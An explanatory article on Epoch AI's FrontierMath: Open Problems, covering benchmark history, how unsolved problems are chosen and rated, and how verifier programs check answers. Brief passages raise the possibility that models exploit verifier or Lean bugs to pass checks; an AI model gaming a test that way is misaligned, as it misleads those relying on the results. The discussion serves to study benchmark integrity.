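# Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems and its first AI solution

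## Why Epoch AI began collecting unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of mathematics problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, launched it in January 2026 to find out whether AI can produce mathematics that people have not. Each problem comes with a verifier, a computer program that can check a proposed answer even though no correct answer is known yet. In March 2026 Epoch confirmed the first solution by an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had solved a problem about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with a list of subsets of those points. In July Epoch removed the problem from the collection because it had decided the problem was not notable enough.

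Epoch describes its subject, on its *Epoch After Hours* podcast page, as the future of artificial intelligence. It employed roughly 30 people in the summer of 2026 and planned to grow to 70, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Its work includes building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule that let researchers compare AI models on the same test. A benchmark stays useful only while models still fail some of it. Once the best models get nearly everything right, researchers call it saturated and look for something harder. Epoch's work on mathematics began with such a search.

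### An exam with an answer key

By 2024, the standard mathematics benchmarks could no longer be used to distinguish the leading models. Epoch recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write harder problems and released FrontierMath that November. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to the QbitAI journalist henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who saw some of the hardest problems, thought they might remain too difficult for AI for several years.

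The problems are original, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private, but their authors know the answers. Epoch sorts them into four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, is research-level. Professors and postdocs wrote most of it, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and then turning the result into a question that a computer could mark. One of them, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026), explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that however abstract the question, the answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits, so nobody has to read a proof and a lucky guess is almost impossible.

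FrontierMath scores rose much faster than expected. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 31% on Tier 4, up from the previous best of 19% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September, OpenAI reported that its new model had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, missing only one of the 41 private problems (*GPT-6 Astra*).

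GPT-6 Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The tier had lasted about fourteen months, though Epoch had once warned on its website that some of these problems might stand for decades. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution came quite close to his own, according to henry.

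The test changed between the March and June scores. OpenAI had found more errors in the problems than it expected, and Epoch began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians then reviewed each one. Epoch reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 338 of the original 350. The Tier 4 scores of 38% and 88% therefore come from somewhat different versions of the test, and some of the earlier misses may have been correct answers that a faulty key marked wrong. It is hard to say how much of the rise this explains. The audit does show that an answer key can contain many errors even when experts write it and other experts vet it.

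### What a known answer leaves open

Mathematicians solved every problem in Tiers 1–4 before any model saw it. A perfect score would show that a model can redo what experts have done, which is a substantial achievement, but not whether it can find something no human has found.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's initial review suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed. Finding it was impressive scholarship, and mathematicians would welcome an assistant that could do this. But the benchmark score doesn't distinguish between reasoning to an answer and finding someone else's theorem.

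Yang-Hui He overstates what the scores show when he says that AI can now solve the generic well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. A Tier 4 problem is one that its author managed to finish in a few weeks and reduce to a single number, and most of the problems mathematicians are stuck on are not like that. His own tally of Epoch's unsolved problems shows a much lower success rate, with ten of 49 solved by the autumn of 2026, five of them by people working with AI.

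Another concern was OpenAI's access to the questions in Tiers 1–4, which it paid for. As of March 2026, it had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with solutions to all 28. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems OpenAI could see with its results on the rest and found no statistically significant difference. On Tier 4, the model scored 55% on the problems OpenAI could not see and 25% on those it could. But outsiders have to take such checks on trust. Unsolved problems mostly remove the worry about leaked solutions, because they have no known solutions.

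In the same round of tests Epoch also gave GPT-5.4 Pro the unsolved problems. It solved none of them. Its one set of novel observations was of a kind that the problem's author had anticipated and considered relatively uninteresting. (The first confirmed solution came from this same model later that month, when people outside Epoch were prompting it.)

### Solved, but how hard was it?

By the time Epoch opened its collection, AI systems had solved a few problems that were open in the literal sense. The best known were Erdős problems, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. There are hundreds of them, which makes them a convenient source of problems to try, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls them something of a central, if informal, benchmark for AI in mathematics.

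These successes were hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the text that launched the pilot in January 2026, asks whether the problems were mathematically significant, how hard people had tried to solve them, and whether the solutions showed anything new about what AI can do. A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is deep or because only a few people have looked at it briefly, and a list of open problems does not show which.

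Yang-Hui He credits two AI systems, Aristotle and Aletheia, with 13 of some 700 Erdős problems. Without knowing which 13, a reader could take this as the start of much larger progress or as solutions to problems that mathematicians had neglected. The people who announce such results also choose which ones to announce. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a later Epoch benchmark built from 68 Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) observe that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study of what AI can do.

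Epoch AI's remedy was to record judgements about the problems before they were solved. It asked mathematicians to propose problems from their own research, say how much a solution would matter, and estimate how many colleagues had made a serious attempt. Epoch AI calls the result "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Scientists preregister an experiment by publishing their predictions and methods beforehand, so that they can't adjust them to fit the outcome. Judgements made after an AI solves a problem could be skewed in a similar way, because the AI's makers have a reason to call the problem important and sceptics have a reason to call it easy.

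The pilot, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates to 27 January 2026, contained 14 problems. They ranged in importance from a graph theory construction that would interest specialists to an algorithm for deciding whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that it can be undone by passing one strand through another once. Finding that algorithm would have been a major event in knot theory. For each problem, Epoch published a write-up of its significance and difficulty, a precise prompt that anyone could paste into an AI system, and a record of the first attempts by AI.

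For those attempts, Epoch AI simply typed the problems into the web versions of GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both models could generally solve the warm-ups, which were easier variants with known solutions, so they could evidently follow the instructions and had the relevant background. Epoch saw little promise in their attempts at the real problems. Sometimes the models kept trying to reach an answer by optimisation when a new idea was probably necessary, and sometimes they identified the problem as open and stopped trying. Epoch suspected that they needed far more time and computing resources, and said it did not know how best to elicit their abilities.

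### What the collection is for

Six months later, AI's ability to do original mathematics was no longer in serious doubt. In May 2026, an AI system had found a counterexample to Erdős's roughly 80-year-old conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. When Epoch relaunched the collection with 50 problems at the end of July, it treated results like this one as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives three remaining purposes for the collection.

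One purpose of the collection is to distinguish problems by significance. Epoch sorts them into four notability tiers, from Moderately Interesting to Breakthrough, based on the opinions of mathematicians, chiefly a three-member editorial board. Readers who hear that AI has solved another open problem can then ask how significant it was.

Another aim is to supply what Epoch calls a denominator. Successes are announced, but nobody reports the problems on which a model got nowhere, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. A fixed list counts the failures too. But some of the problems probably have no solution, so even a perfect mathematician could not solve them all, and every problem has to be of a kind that a program can check, which rules out a large part of mathematics. Epoch also retires a problem once somebody has solved it, because later models could look up the answer. The list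 can therefore measure AI as a whole, but it yields no score for comparing one model with the next.

The last purpose is to watch for AI developing new theory. As of July 2026, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. In the commentary section of Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, a member of the editorial board, describes existing knowledge as a spiky shape, with wide gaps between the spikes because mathematicians are so specialised. He says AI has proved very good at filling these gaps by connecting things that people already know, and he sees the large open question as whether it can extend the outer boundary. The unit distance result filled a gap in this sense by bringing deep results from number theory into combinatorics.

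Of the three purposes, this seems the one the collection is least able to serve by itself. A verifier can accept or reject an answer but can't show where it came from. Epoch concedes that it can't know which problems, if any, require new theory until someone studies the solutions. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is also on the board, warns that some solutions may turn out to be existing ideas or computing power applied on a larger scale. Mathematicians will therefore still have to read the solutions to find any that contain new theory.

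In January Epoch AI had also said, more speculatively, that it hoped the collection would help track "research taste", meaning AI systems' ability to choose the right direction to pursue and notice the right patterns. It reasoned that theoretical mathematics depends on ideas that are hard to find, so a system that solves problems which have resisted serious human effort might be on its way to better-than-human taste in general. Epoch AI also doubted this, because mathematics might be unusually easy for machines, like chess and Go, since it is so formal, or AI systems might solve the problems in ways that mathematicians find inelegant.

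Another reason for doubt is that much of a researcher's taste lies in deciding which questions are worth asking, and mathematicians have already chosen the questions on the list. Solving them would be, at most, evidence of taste in how to approach a given problem. Yang-Hui He, who has proposed a test for conjectures that AI comes up with on its own, wrote in late 2026 that no major conjecture had yet passed it. Epoch did not mention taste in its July statement of purposes.

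The main dates, which come largely from the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, are these:

- **27 January 2026:** Epoch releases the pilot with 14 problems.
- **March 2026:** Epoch confirms the first AI solution, GPT-5.4 Pro's answer to the hypergraph problem.
- **31 July 2026:** Epoch expands the collection to 50 problems and removes the hypergraph problem as not notable enough.
- **16 September 2026:** Epoch adds the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

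## How problems are proposed, selected and rated

Epoch AI gets most of its problems from working mathematicians, who suggest questions from their own research that they would like to see solved. It does not look for questions that are especially hard for AI. After the pilot, Epoch advertised for more problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, and set five conditions. The problem must be unsolved, and at least two professional mathematicians must have tried to solve it. A solution would have to merit publication in at least a standard specialty journal and be somewhat likely to lead to new mathematics. A program on an ordinary laptop should be able to check a proposed answer in under an hour. Finally, an answer that a program can check should be likely to exist.

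After a short exchange about the details, Epoch usually offers the proposer a paid contract. The contributor then writes an account of the problem's history and significance, the verifier with its test cases, and the exact prompt for AI systems, and fills in a short questionnaire. The fee depends on the amount of work, mostly on how complicated the verifier is. Contributors may keep working on their own problems. Mathematicians do sometimes solve a problem first, and Epoch had to drop one it had already accepted when somebody published a solution.

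Much of the work is turning a research question into one that a program can check the answer to. Mathematicians usually want to know whether something holds in every case, but no program can verify infinitely many cases, so the contributor has to ask for a concrete object or an algorithm whose discovery would more or less settle the question. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Daniel Litt says that this step involves some pretty interesting mathematics, and he hopes colleagues will try it on their favourite conjectures.

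### The questionnaire

One of the pilot's problems, about a group called M23, shows what the completed questionnaire looks like. Every polynomial has a Galois group, which consists of the ways of rearranging its roots that preserve all the algebraic relations between them. The inverse Galois problem is whether every finite group arises in this way from a polynomial with rational coefficients. M23 is a group of rearrangements of 23 objects. It belongs to the sporadic simple groups, 26 exceptional groups that fit into none of the infinite families, and by 2026 it was the only one of them for which nobody had found a polynomial. Epoch's own staff contributed this problem, so not every rating in the pilot came from an outside mathematician. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* gives their answers:

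| Question | Answer for M23 |
|---|---|
| How many mathematicians know the problem very well? | Most of those in the subfield, about 100 |
| How many have made a serious attempt to solve it? | 5–10 |
| How long would an expert need? | 3–12 months |
| How notable would a solution be? | A major advance in a subfield |
| Where would a solution appear? | In a strong specialty journal |
| Would a solution lead to more interesting mathematics? | Fairly likely |
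| How likely is the problem to be solvable as stated? | 95–99% |

About a hundred people knew this problem well, but the staff thought that no more than ten had seriously tried it. Epoch AI reports that estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously tried each pilot problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. These numbers are probably rough too, because mathematicians seldom publish their failures and contributors can count only the attempts they have heard of.

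The question about time is more speculative. Contributors guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem, working on it full time, would need to have a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. They generally stressed that these guesses were quite possibly no better than noise. Epoch published them anyway because it thought such a wide range must carry at least a bit of information. The guesses seem good enough to tell a problem of a few weeks from one of several years, but I would not use them to rank the problems in between.

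### Four tiers of notability

In the pilot, contributors rated the notability of their own problems. They knew the problems better than anyone, but they had also chosen them because they wanted to see them solved, and a number theorist and a graph theorist may not mean the same thing by "major advance". For the July 2026 version, Epoch had its editorial board review the submissions. The board consists of Litt, Thomas Bloom and Dan Romik, a professor at the University of California, Davis. Epoch AI also spelled out what each tier means:

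- Moderately Interesting: somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- Solid Result: a strong specialist would be content if a typical piece of their work dealt with a problem at this level. People outside the subfield would probably pay little attention.
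- Major Advance: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory or graph theory, would notice the result and would probably set aside time to learn roughly how the solution goes.
- Breakthrough: even a typical mathematician from a different area would want to hear about the result, which would be a contender for one of the year's best in the whole of mathematics.

To be included, a problem must at least meet the conditions of the bottom tier. These are stricter than the advertised requirement that two mathematicians have tried the problem, which two co-authors could meet by working on it together for a month. The bottom tier is the only one with conditions an outsider could look up, since the upper three depend on how mathematicians would react to a result that does not exist yet.

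Where more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one. It thought downgrading a problem after somebody had solved it would be disappointing, whereas it could always say that a solution was more interesting than expected. This caution suits a collection meant to fix judgements in advance. Epoch could learn from the hypergraph problem, which its contributor had rated moderately interesting but which failed to meet the new minimum after AI had already solved it.

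One problem rated Moderately Interesting concerns books in graph theory. A book is a set of triangles that all share one edge, like pages on a spine. Take some points, join every pair with a line, and colour each line red or blue. With enough points, every colouring contains either a red book with *n* − 1 pages or a blue book with *n* pages. Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs*, the write-up for this problem, traces the question to Rousseau and Sheehan, who proved in 1978 that 4*n* − 1 points are always enough. Later work showed that 4*n* − 2 points are not enough for any *n* up to 21, or for an infinite family of values. The problem in Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* is to find an algorithm that proves this for every *n* by colouring the lines between 4*n* − 2 points so that neither book appears.

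The pilot's example of a Solid Result was a problem in algebraic geometry. The task was to construct del Pezzo surfaces, a restricted kind of surface, with as many singular points as one likes. A singular point is where a surface isn't smooth, like the tip of a cone. The surfaces had to exist over a number system in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and a construction would have uncovered a phenomenon special to small number systems of this sort. The pilot's example of a Major Advance was the M23 problem.

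One of the Breakthrough problems is to find a faster way of factoring, or recovering two prime numbers from their product. The best method for a non-quantum computer depends on the size of the primes, so a solver can succeed by beating any of three established methods in the range where that method is best. According to Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, the required margin is large enough that a passing program very probably contains a new algorithm, not just a faster implementation of an old one.

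The tiers rate how much mathematicians would care about a solution, which is different from how hard it is to find. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation in two unknowns, and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent rational solutions that one needs to generate the rest. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29 in 2024, which was the first improvement on the record in eighteen years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* asks for a curve of rank at least 30 and rates this as only Moderately Interesting. Epoch hoped that a solution would come from a useful new idea, but a new record does not guarantee one. (A team using Claude found such a curve in August 2026.)

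### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI leaves out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe to be true. If such a conjecture is true, no counterexample exists, so no AI system could find one and we would learn nothing from its failure. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. An even number that broke this rule would be easy to check, unless it was astronomically large, but mathematicians believe that none exists.

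For the pilot, Epoch aimed for problems that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. A problem may be unsolvable as stated even though an answer exists, because the answer is too large for the verifier to handle. In the M23 problem, for example, every coefficient of the polynomial had to have fewer than 100 digits, so the staff's estimate of 95–99% had to account for both the existence of a polynomial and this limit. Mathematicians who gave a probability between 50% and 80% often said they were very uncertain about that estimate.

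For the July version, Epoch AI accepted a higher risk that problems had no solution. It still excluded problems where the consensus was that no solution existed, but it admitted some where mathematicians had no strong view either way, especially if the problem was significant. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which is that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as the ordinary sphere is also equivalent to it for the purposes of calculus. By combining very rough guesses about each problem, Epoch estimated that at least 10% of the 50 problems (5) were very likely unsolvable, and that the share was "probably (hopefully)" below 40% (20).

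According to its changelog, Epoch AI has already removed a problem about stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients, which are numbers that arise in algebra, because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier.

A single failure is therefore weak evidence that an AI system lacks ability, because the problem may be unsolvable. Failures across a whole tier are more informative. Suppose that a tier has four problems and each has a one-in-four chance of being unsolvable. If those chances are independent, all four will be unsolvable only about 0.4% of the time, so if AI failed at all of them, one could reasonably attribute most of the failures to the AI's lack of ability. Epoch AI recommends reading the results in roughly this way, by asking whether AI has solved several problems at one level of significance and none at the next. This reasoning is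 weakest for the most significant problems, because Epoch was more willing to accept those even if they might be unsolvable.

An AI system might prove that the object a problem asks for does not exist. Such a proof could be as valuable as finding the object, but the verifier cannot accept it, so Epoch AI relies on mathematicians to assess it through their usual processes. If they accept the proof, Epoch will mark the problem as solved by AI if AI did most of the work, or remove the problem if people did.

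### From 14 problems to 50

In February 2026, Epoch AI added two problems to the original 14. One was to show that certain short equations have infinitely many whole-number solutions. The other was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A larger expansion on 31 July brought the total to 50. Epoch AI said in its announcement that AI had already solved three of these.

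Epoch dropped several of the early problems. The July removals included two of the four examples it had used to introduce the pilot: the del Pezzo surfaces and the algorithm for knots with unknotting number one. Epoch removed these two because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of them was the only one of the four examples rated a Breakthrough.

Epoch had wanted to spread the pilot's problems evenly over the four tiers, but it had less control over their fields. Ideally, it would have used a random sample of all unsolved problems in mathematics, but the need for a verifier favours questions about concrete objects, and Epoch found most of these in combinatorics and number theory. The July version still leans towards those two fields but includes problems from other fields, such as one about elections in which voters approve candidates for a committee.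 Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* is a problem in analysis. The task is to find an infinite family of polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 and which stay large, in a certain average sense, on the circle of radius 1. It is also rated Moderately Interesting.

### The board's reservations

The board members helped choose the problems. One of them, Bloom, writes in Epoch AI's commentary that all the problems are at least reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians. He admits that this sounds like a low bar, but thinks it is the best one can realistically hope for, because tastes differ widely, even within the board. He expects every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling, and will be satisfied if they also find others that obviously belong.

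Litt calls the collection "a messy project". He does not care for some of its problems, though he is willing to defer to the specialists. He suspects that the existing literature may already essentially contain the solutions to some of them. He is also wary of problems whose goal is to set a new record, because one can judge them only afterwards.

Romik is more enthusiastic. He found all the problems interesting and their variety inspiring, although he notes that they cover only a small fraction of mathematical research. He also argues that their being open is a strong and honest signal of how difficult they are. This goes too far if he means openness alone, since Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems were open mainly because they had received little attention. The evidence of difficulty has to come from the record of serious attempts, and two teams are not many. Bloom is more careful.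 He says only that the problems have a reasonable probability of being beyond current techniques, and that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty before somebody found a short and elegant proof.

Epoch AI accepts that its selection is subjective. It defended its approach most directly in September, when it launched FrontierMath Erdős, for which Bloom alone picked the problems. It quoted his remark about baffling inclusions and argued that even a coarse categorisation was a marked improvement on what existed before. The tiers are more helpful than an unsorted list of open problems, though mathematicians would disagree about where many of the problems belong.

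## How a program checks an answer nobody knows

In the problem about books in graph theory, at *n* = 100, the solver has to colour the lines between 398 points red or blue so that neither forbidden book appears. There are 79,003 lines, so the number of possible colourings has more than 23,000 digits, and no computer could try them all. To check one colouring, a program goes through the red lines and, for each one, counts the points that red lines join to both of its ends. This count is the number of pages in the largest red book with that line as its spine. The program then does the same for the blue lines. If no red count reaches 99 and no blue count reaches 100, the colouring is correct. The check takes roughly 31 million small steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

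The person who writes this program needs to know what makes a colouring correct, but doesn't need to know a correct colouring. Most mathematics can't be checked this easily, because mathematicians publish their proofs in prose and other mathematicians have to read them, which is slow and error-prone. When Epoch AI launched the pilot, it did not trust AI systems to mark advanced proofs either, so it looked for problems with what Adamczewski and Bloom call a generator–verifier gap, where an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

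Some of the verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others run specialised mathematical software. They also differ in how much an accepted answer proves.

### A single object

The simplest verifiers check one object. For the M23 problem, the solver submits a polynomial of degree 23, written in the notation of the algebra program Magma. A computer can quickly check whether it has the required Galois group. When Epoch AI set the problem, no known technique could find such a polynomial, not even large, highly optimised searches. For the Hadamard matrix of order 668, a program can check that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 places.

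If the software is correct, passing the check proves that the answer is right, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check with a different program. Huang, Jackson and colleagues later produced an explicit polynomial with this group in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, which shows that one exists.

The program cannot measure how much mathematics went into finding an object it accepts. An AI company might run a well-designed search on a supercomputer for a month and succeed with less insight than the contributor expected. A model might also use an old result that had already solved most of the problem. Epoch AI published both caveats in January so that it could raise them later without seeming to change its standards.

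### An algorithm for every size

The book problem asks for a colouring at every *n*, so the solver submits a short Python program that takes *n* and returns the colouring as a string of 0s and 1s. The program must finish within a minute on a typical laptop for *n* up to 100. For problems of this kind, the verifier runs the program on sizes that have no known construction and are too large for a search.

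Each colouring that passes proves the result only for its own *n*. Epoch AI regards success on such a test as strong evidence that the algorithm works for all the other values, but a mathematician would still have to read the program and prove that it always works.

The inference depends on the assumption that search can't reach the test sizes, and the sizes it can reach have grown quickly. In the write-up for the book problem, the contributor thought that an expert could extend the known cases from *n* = 21 to about 30 with days or weeks of computing. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 David Turturean had used AI models to find two more infinite families and to write a search program that covered all the remaining values up to 56. Others have since added further families and single cases, including *n* = 70. None of this is the general construction that the contributor wants, but someone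 could combine enough families and stored colourings to pass a test that stopped at moderate sizes, so the test has to include sizes that they don't cover.

### Evidence short of proof

For some problems, Epoch accepts strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. The factoring verifier multiplies two random primes, gives the product to the submitted program and times how long the program takes to recover the primes. The program gets at most 20 such numbers and 30 minutes in total. For each correct answer, the verifier estimates how long the best known classical method would have needed on the same machine. The program passes if it is more than 160,000 times faster than that estimate on at least one number.

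Epoch AI gets this factor by multiplying three numbers: 16 because the program may use several processor cores at once, 10 for errors in the estimate, and 1,000 for the improvement it wants. A program that spends the whole half hour on one number must pick one that would take the best known method about nine years.

Multiplying the two primes would confirm that such a program had factored that number. But the test would not prove that the method works on other numbers or show how its running time grows as the numbers get larger. Calling the result a breakthrough rests on the well-supported belief that nobody could be so fast without a new algorithm. The threshold is also so high that a program 10,000 times faster than any known method would score zero, and Epoch acknowledges that the verifier could reject notable improvements.

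A problem about irrational numbers has a similar gap between the test and the theorem. In 1979 Roger Apéry proved that ζ(3), the sum of 1/*n*³ over all positive whole numbers *n*, is not a fraction. He used a recurrence, a rule that computes each term of a sequence from earlier ones. Two choices of starting values give two sequences whose ratios approach ζ(3) too quickly for it to be a fraction. Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* asks for recurrences that do the same for five other constants, such as ζ(5), the sum of 1/*n*⁵.

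The conditions for such a proof must hold for every term, but the verifier checks only the first 650. A recurrence that broke down at the next term would pass and prove nothing. This is very unlikely, but someone would still have to rule it out. The verifier can also reject a valid answer, because it requires the approximations to improve at least as fast as a rate fixed in advance. When a proof that ζ(5) is irrational did appear, Epoch marked the problem as solved even though the proof did not have the required form.

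In July, Epoch AI said it had tried to tune its verifiers so that any answer they accepted was essentially certain to be interesting in some way. It expected them to need more tuning.

### Testing the verifiers

Epoch tests verifiers on the warm-ups, because nobody has a correct answer to the real problem. For M23, the warm-up asks for a polynomial whose Galois group is M22, a related group for which mathematicians know many such polynomials. A verifier that rejected one of them would be faulty. Contributors also supply test cases, and Epoch reviews the code, partly with leading AI models.

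These checks catch ordinary bugs but are less useful for predicting what a solution to the unsolved problem will look like. It may be larger than the warm-up answer, take longer to run or have a form the contributor did not expect. A correct warm-up answer also does not show that the verifier would reject a clever wrong one.

Epoch AI warned from the start that a verifier might accept an answer that lacks the conceptual advance the contributor hoped for. Daniel Litt, in his commentary for Epoch AI, also expects that some verifiers may test something weaker than the intended problem or have a vulnerability that a model can find, and concludes that human review will still be essential.

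### Three withdrawals

The verifier for the knot problem had to judge an algorithm without being able to check its reasoning. The algorithm had to take a knot diagram, a flat drawing in which strands cross over and under one another, and decide whether switching a single crossing could undo the knot. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always do this. Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one* explains that the problem is hard because it requires considering every possible drawing of the same knot. Even the simplest drawing may not contain the crossing that matters, and there is no obvious limit on how complicated a drawing that does contain it might be.

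According to Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One*, the verifier used 300 hidden drawings with up to 100 crossings each. The knots had unknotting numbers of 0, 1 or 2, and an algorithm had to classify all 300 correctly within one hour, an average of 12 seconds per drawing. Epoch had to know the answers in advance, so the test could only include knots that somebody could already classify. Epoch recognised that an AI system might pass by combining many ad hoc methods, and planned to add harder examples if that happened.

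The verifier could also reject a correct solution. An algorithm that always gave the right answer but took a day per knot would prove that the question is decidable, a major result, yet it would fail the test because of the time limit. Harder examples would make such failures more likely. When Epoch withdrew the problem in July, it said only that the verifier could miss correct solutions, but the time limit alone seems a good enough reason to withdraw it.

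The del Pezzo surface problem was withdrawn on the same day for the same stated reason, but its difficulties were more practical. The best examples known in the relevant number system had seven singular points, and the contributor believed there was no upper limit. Epoch first asked for a surface with at least eight. After each success, it planned to ask for one with more points than the last, and it would treat ten successes as evidence of a general construction.

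The prompt in Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* offers three ways to describe a surface, called Methods A, B and C, so that the algebra program Macaulay2 can check it. On 27 June, Epoch AI announced that the verifier could not handle Method C without modification. The contributor states in Epoch AI's *KLT del Pezzo Surface in Characteristic 3* that Method C had produced the record of seven, so a solver who extended the most successful known approach could not have had the answer accepted. Epoch removed the problem a month later.

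The difficulty with the stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients was the size of the answer. A Littlewood-Richardson coefficient is a whole number computed from three lists of whole numbers. When every entry in the lists is multiplied by *t*, its value becomes a polynomial in *t*. Ronald King, Christophe Tollu and Frédéric Toumazet conjectured that this polynomial never has a negative coefficient. The contributor expected the conjecture to be false, and the task was to find three lists that disprove it.

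Epoch AI's *A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial* limits each list to seven entries with a sum of at most 30, because larger lists make the computation very slow. In Epoch AI's *Stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, the contributor says it was already hard to get past about six entries and suggests searching up to 20. The verifier therefore covered only a small part of the range where the contributor hoped to find a counterexample. Epoch withdrew the problem in September, but the conjecture may still be false.

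Verifier faults led to the withdrawal of the knot and surface problems, two of the first 16 in the collection, within about six months. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, and Bloom, who sits on the editorial board, cite these withdrawals as evidence that verifiers written separately for each problem are error-prone.

### Why Epoch did not require Lean

When Epoch AI advertised for problems, it specified that an ordinary program, "not Lean", should be able to check the answers. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Asking for complete proofs in Lean would have let Epoch include general statements as well as concrete objects.

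Its reasons in January all concerned Lean's immaturity. Many subfields still lacked foundations written in Lean. Even when Lean could express a problem, it might not yet be able to express the concepts needed for the solution. Lean had also been used much less than other programming languages, so it probably still contained obscure bugs that AI models could exploit.

In July, Epoch AI added that it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write proofs in Lean. Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than writing it in ordinary mathematical prose. The AI-generated solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in prose, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code was needed to derive one deep result that the prose proof could cite. A model that found the prose proof but could not write the Lean version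 would have scored nothing on a test that required Lean.

Bloom sees the two kinds of benchmark as complementary. In his commentary for Epoch AI, he says that in many areas it is much harder to formalise an argument than to find an intuitive path that seems to work, and he wants to see what AI can do when it is free to explore. He also hoped somebody would soon compile a carefully chosen list of problems stated in Lean, and he then helped to create one, FrontierMath Erdős.

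In their paper on that benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom describe what Lean offers in return for the extra work. One widely used checker replaces dozens of separate programs, and an accepted answer is a proof, not just evidence for one. A model can also succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, so a proof of the Littlewood-Richardson conjecture would count as much as a counterexample.

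Epoch's concerns about immaturity have since become less pressing. By September, Epoch AI expected that bugs in Lean would very rarely let a false proof through. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these results came with a complete Lean proof. That is less than half, but AI can evidently formalise a good deal of new mathematics. The argument for measuring the two abilities separately is now stronger than the argument from immaturity.

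### A preference for examples

Each verifier needs something concrete to check, so the collection favours questions that can be answered with an example or an algorithm. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Dan Romik illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Disproving it would suit a verifier, because a solver could exhibit a zero in the wrong place, whereas proving it would not, because a proof has to cover infinitely many zeros.

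Epoch AI worried in January that AI might be unusually good at the kind of problem a program can check. Progress on the collection would then be weak evidence of AI's ability in the rest of mathematics. Romik expected AI to have roughly these strengths. In July he predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly present counterexamples or rare objects.

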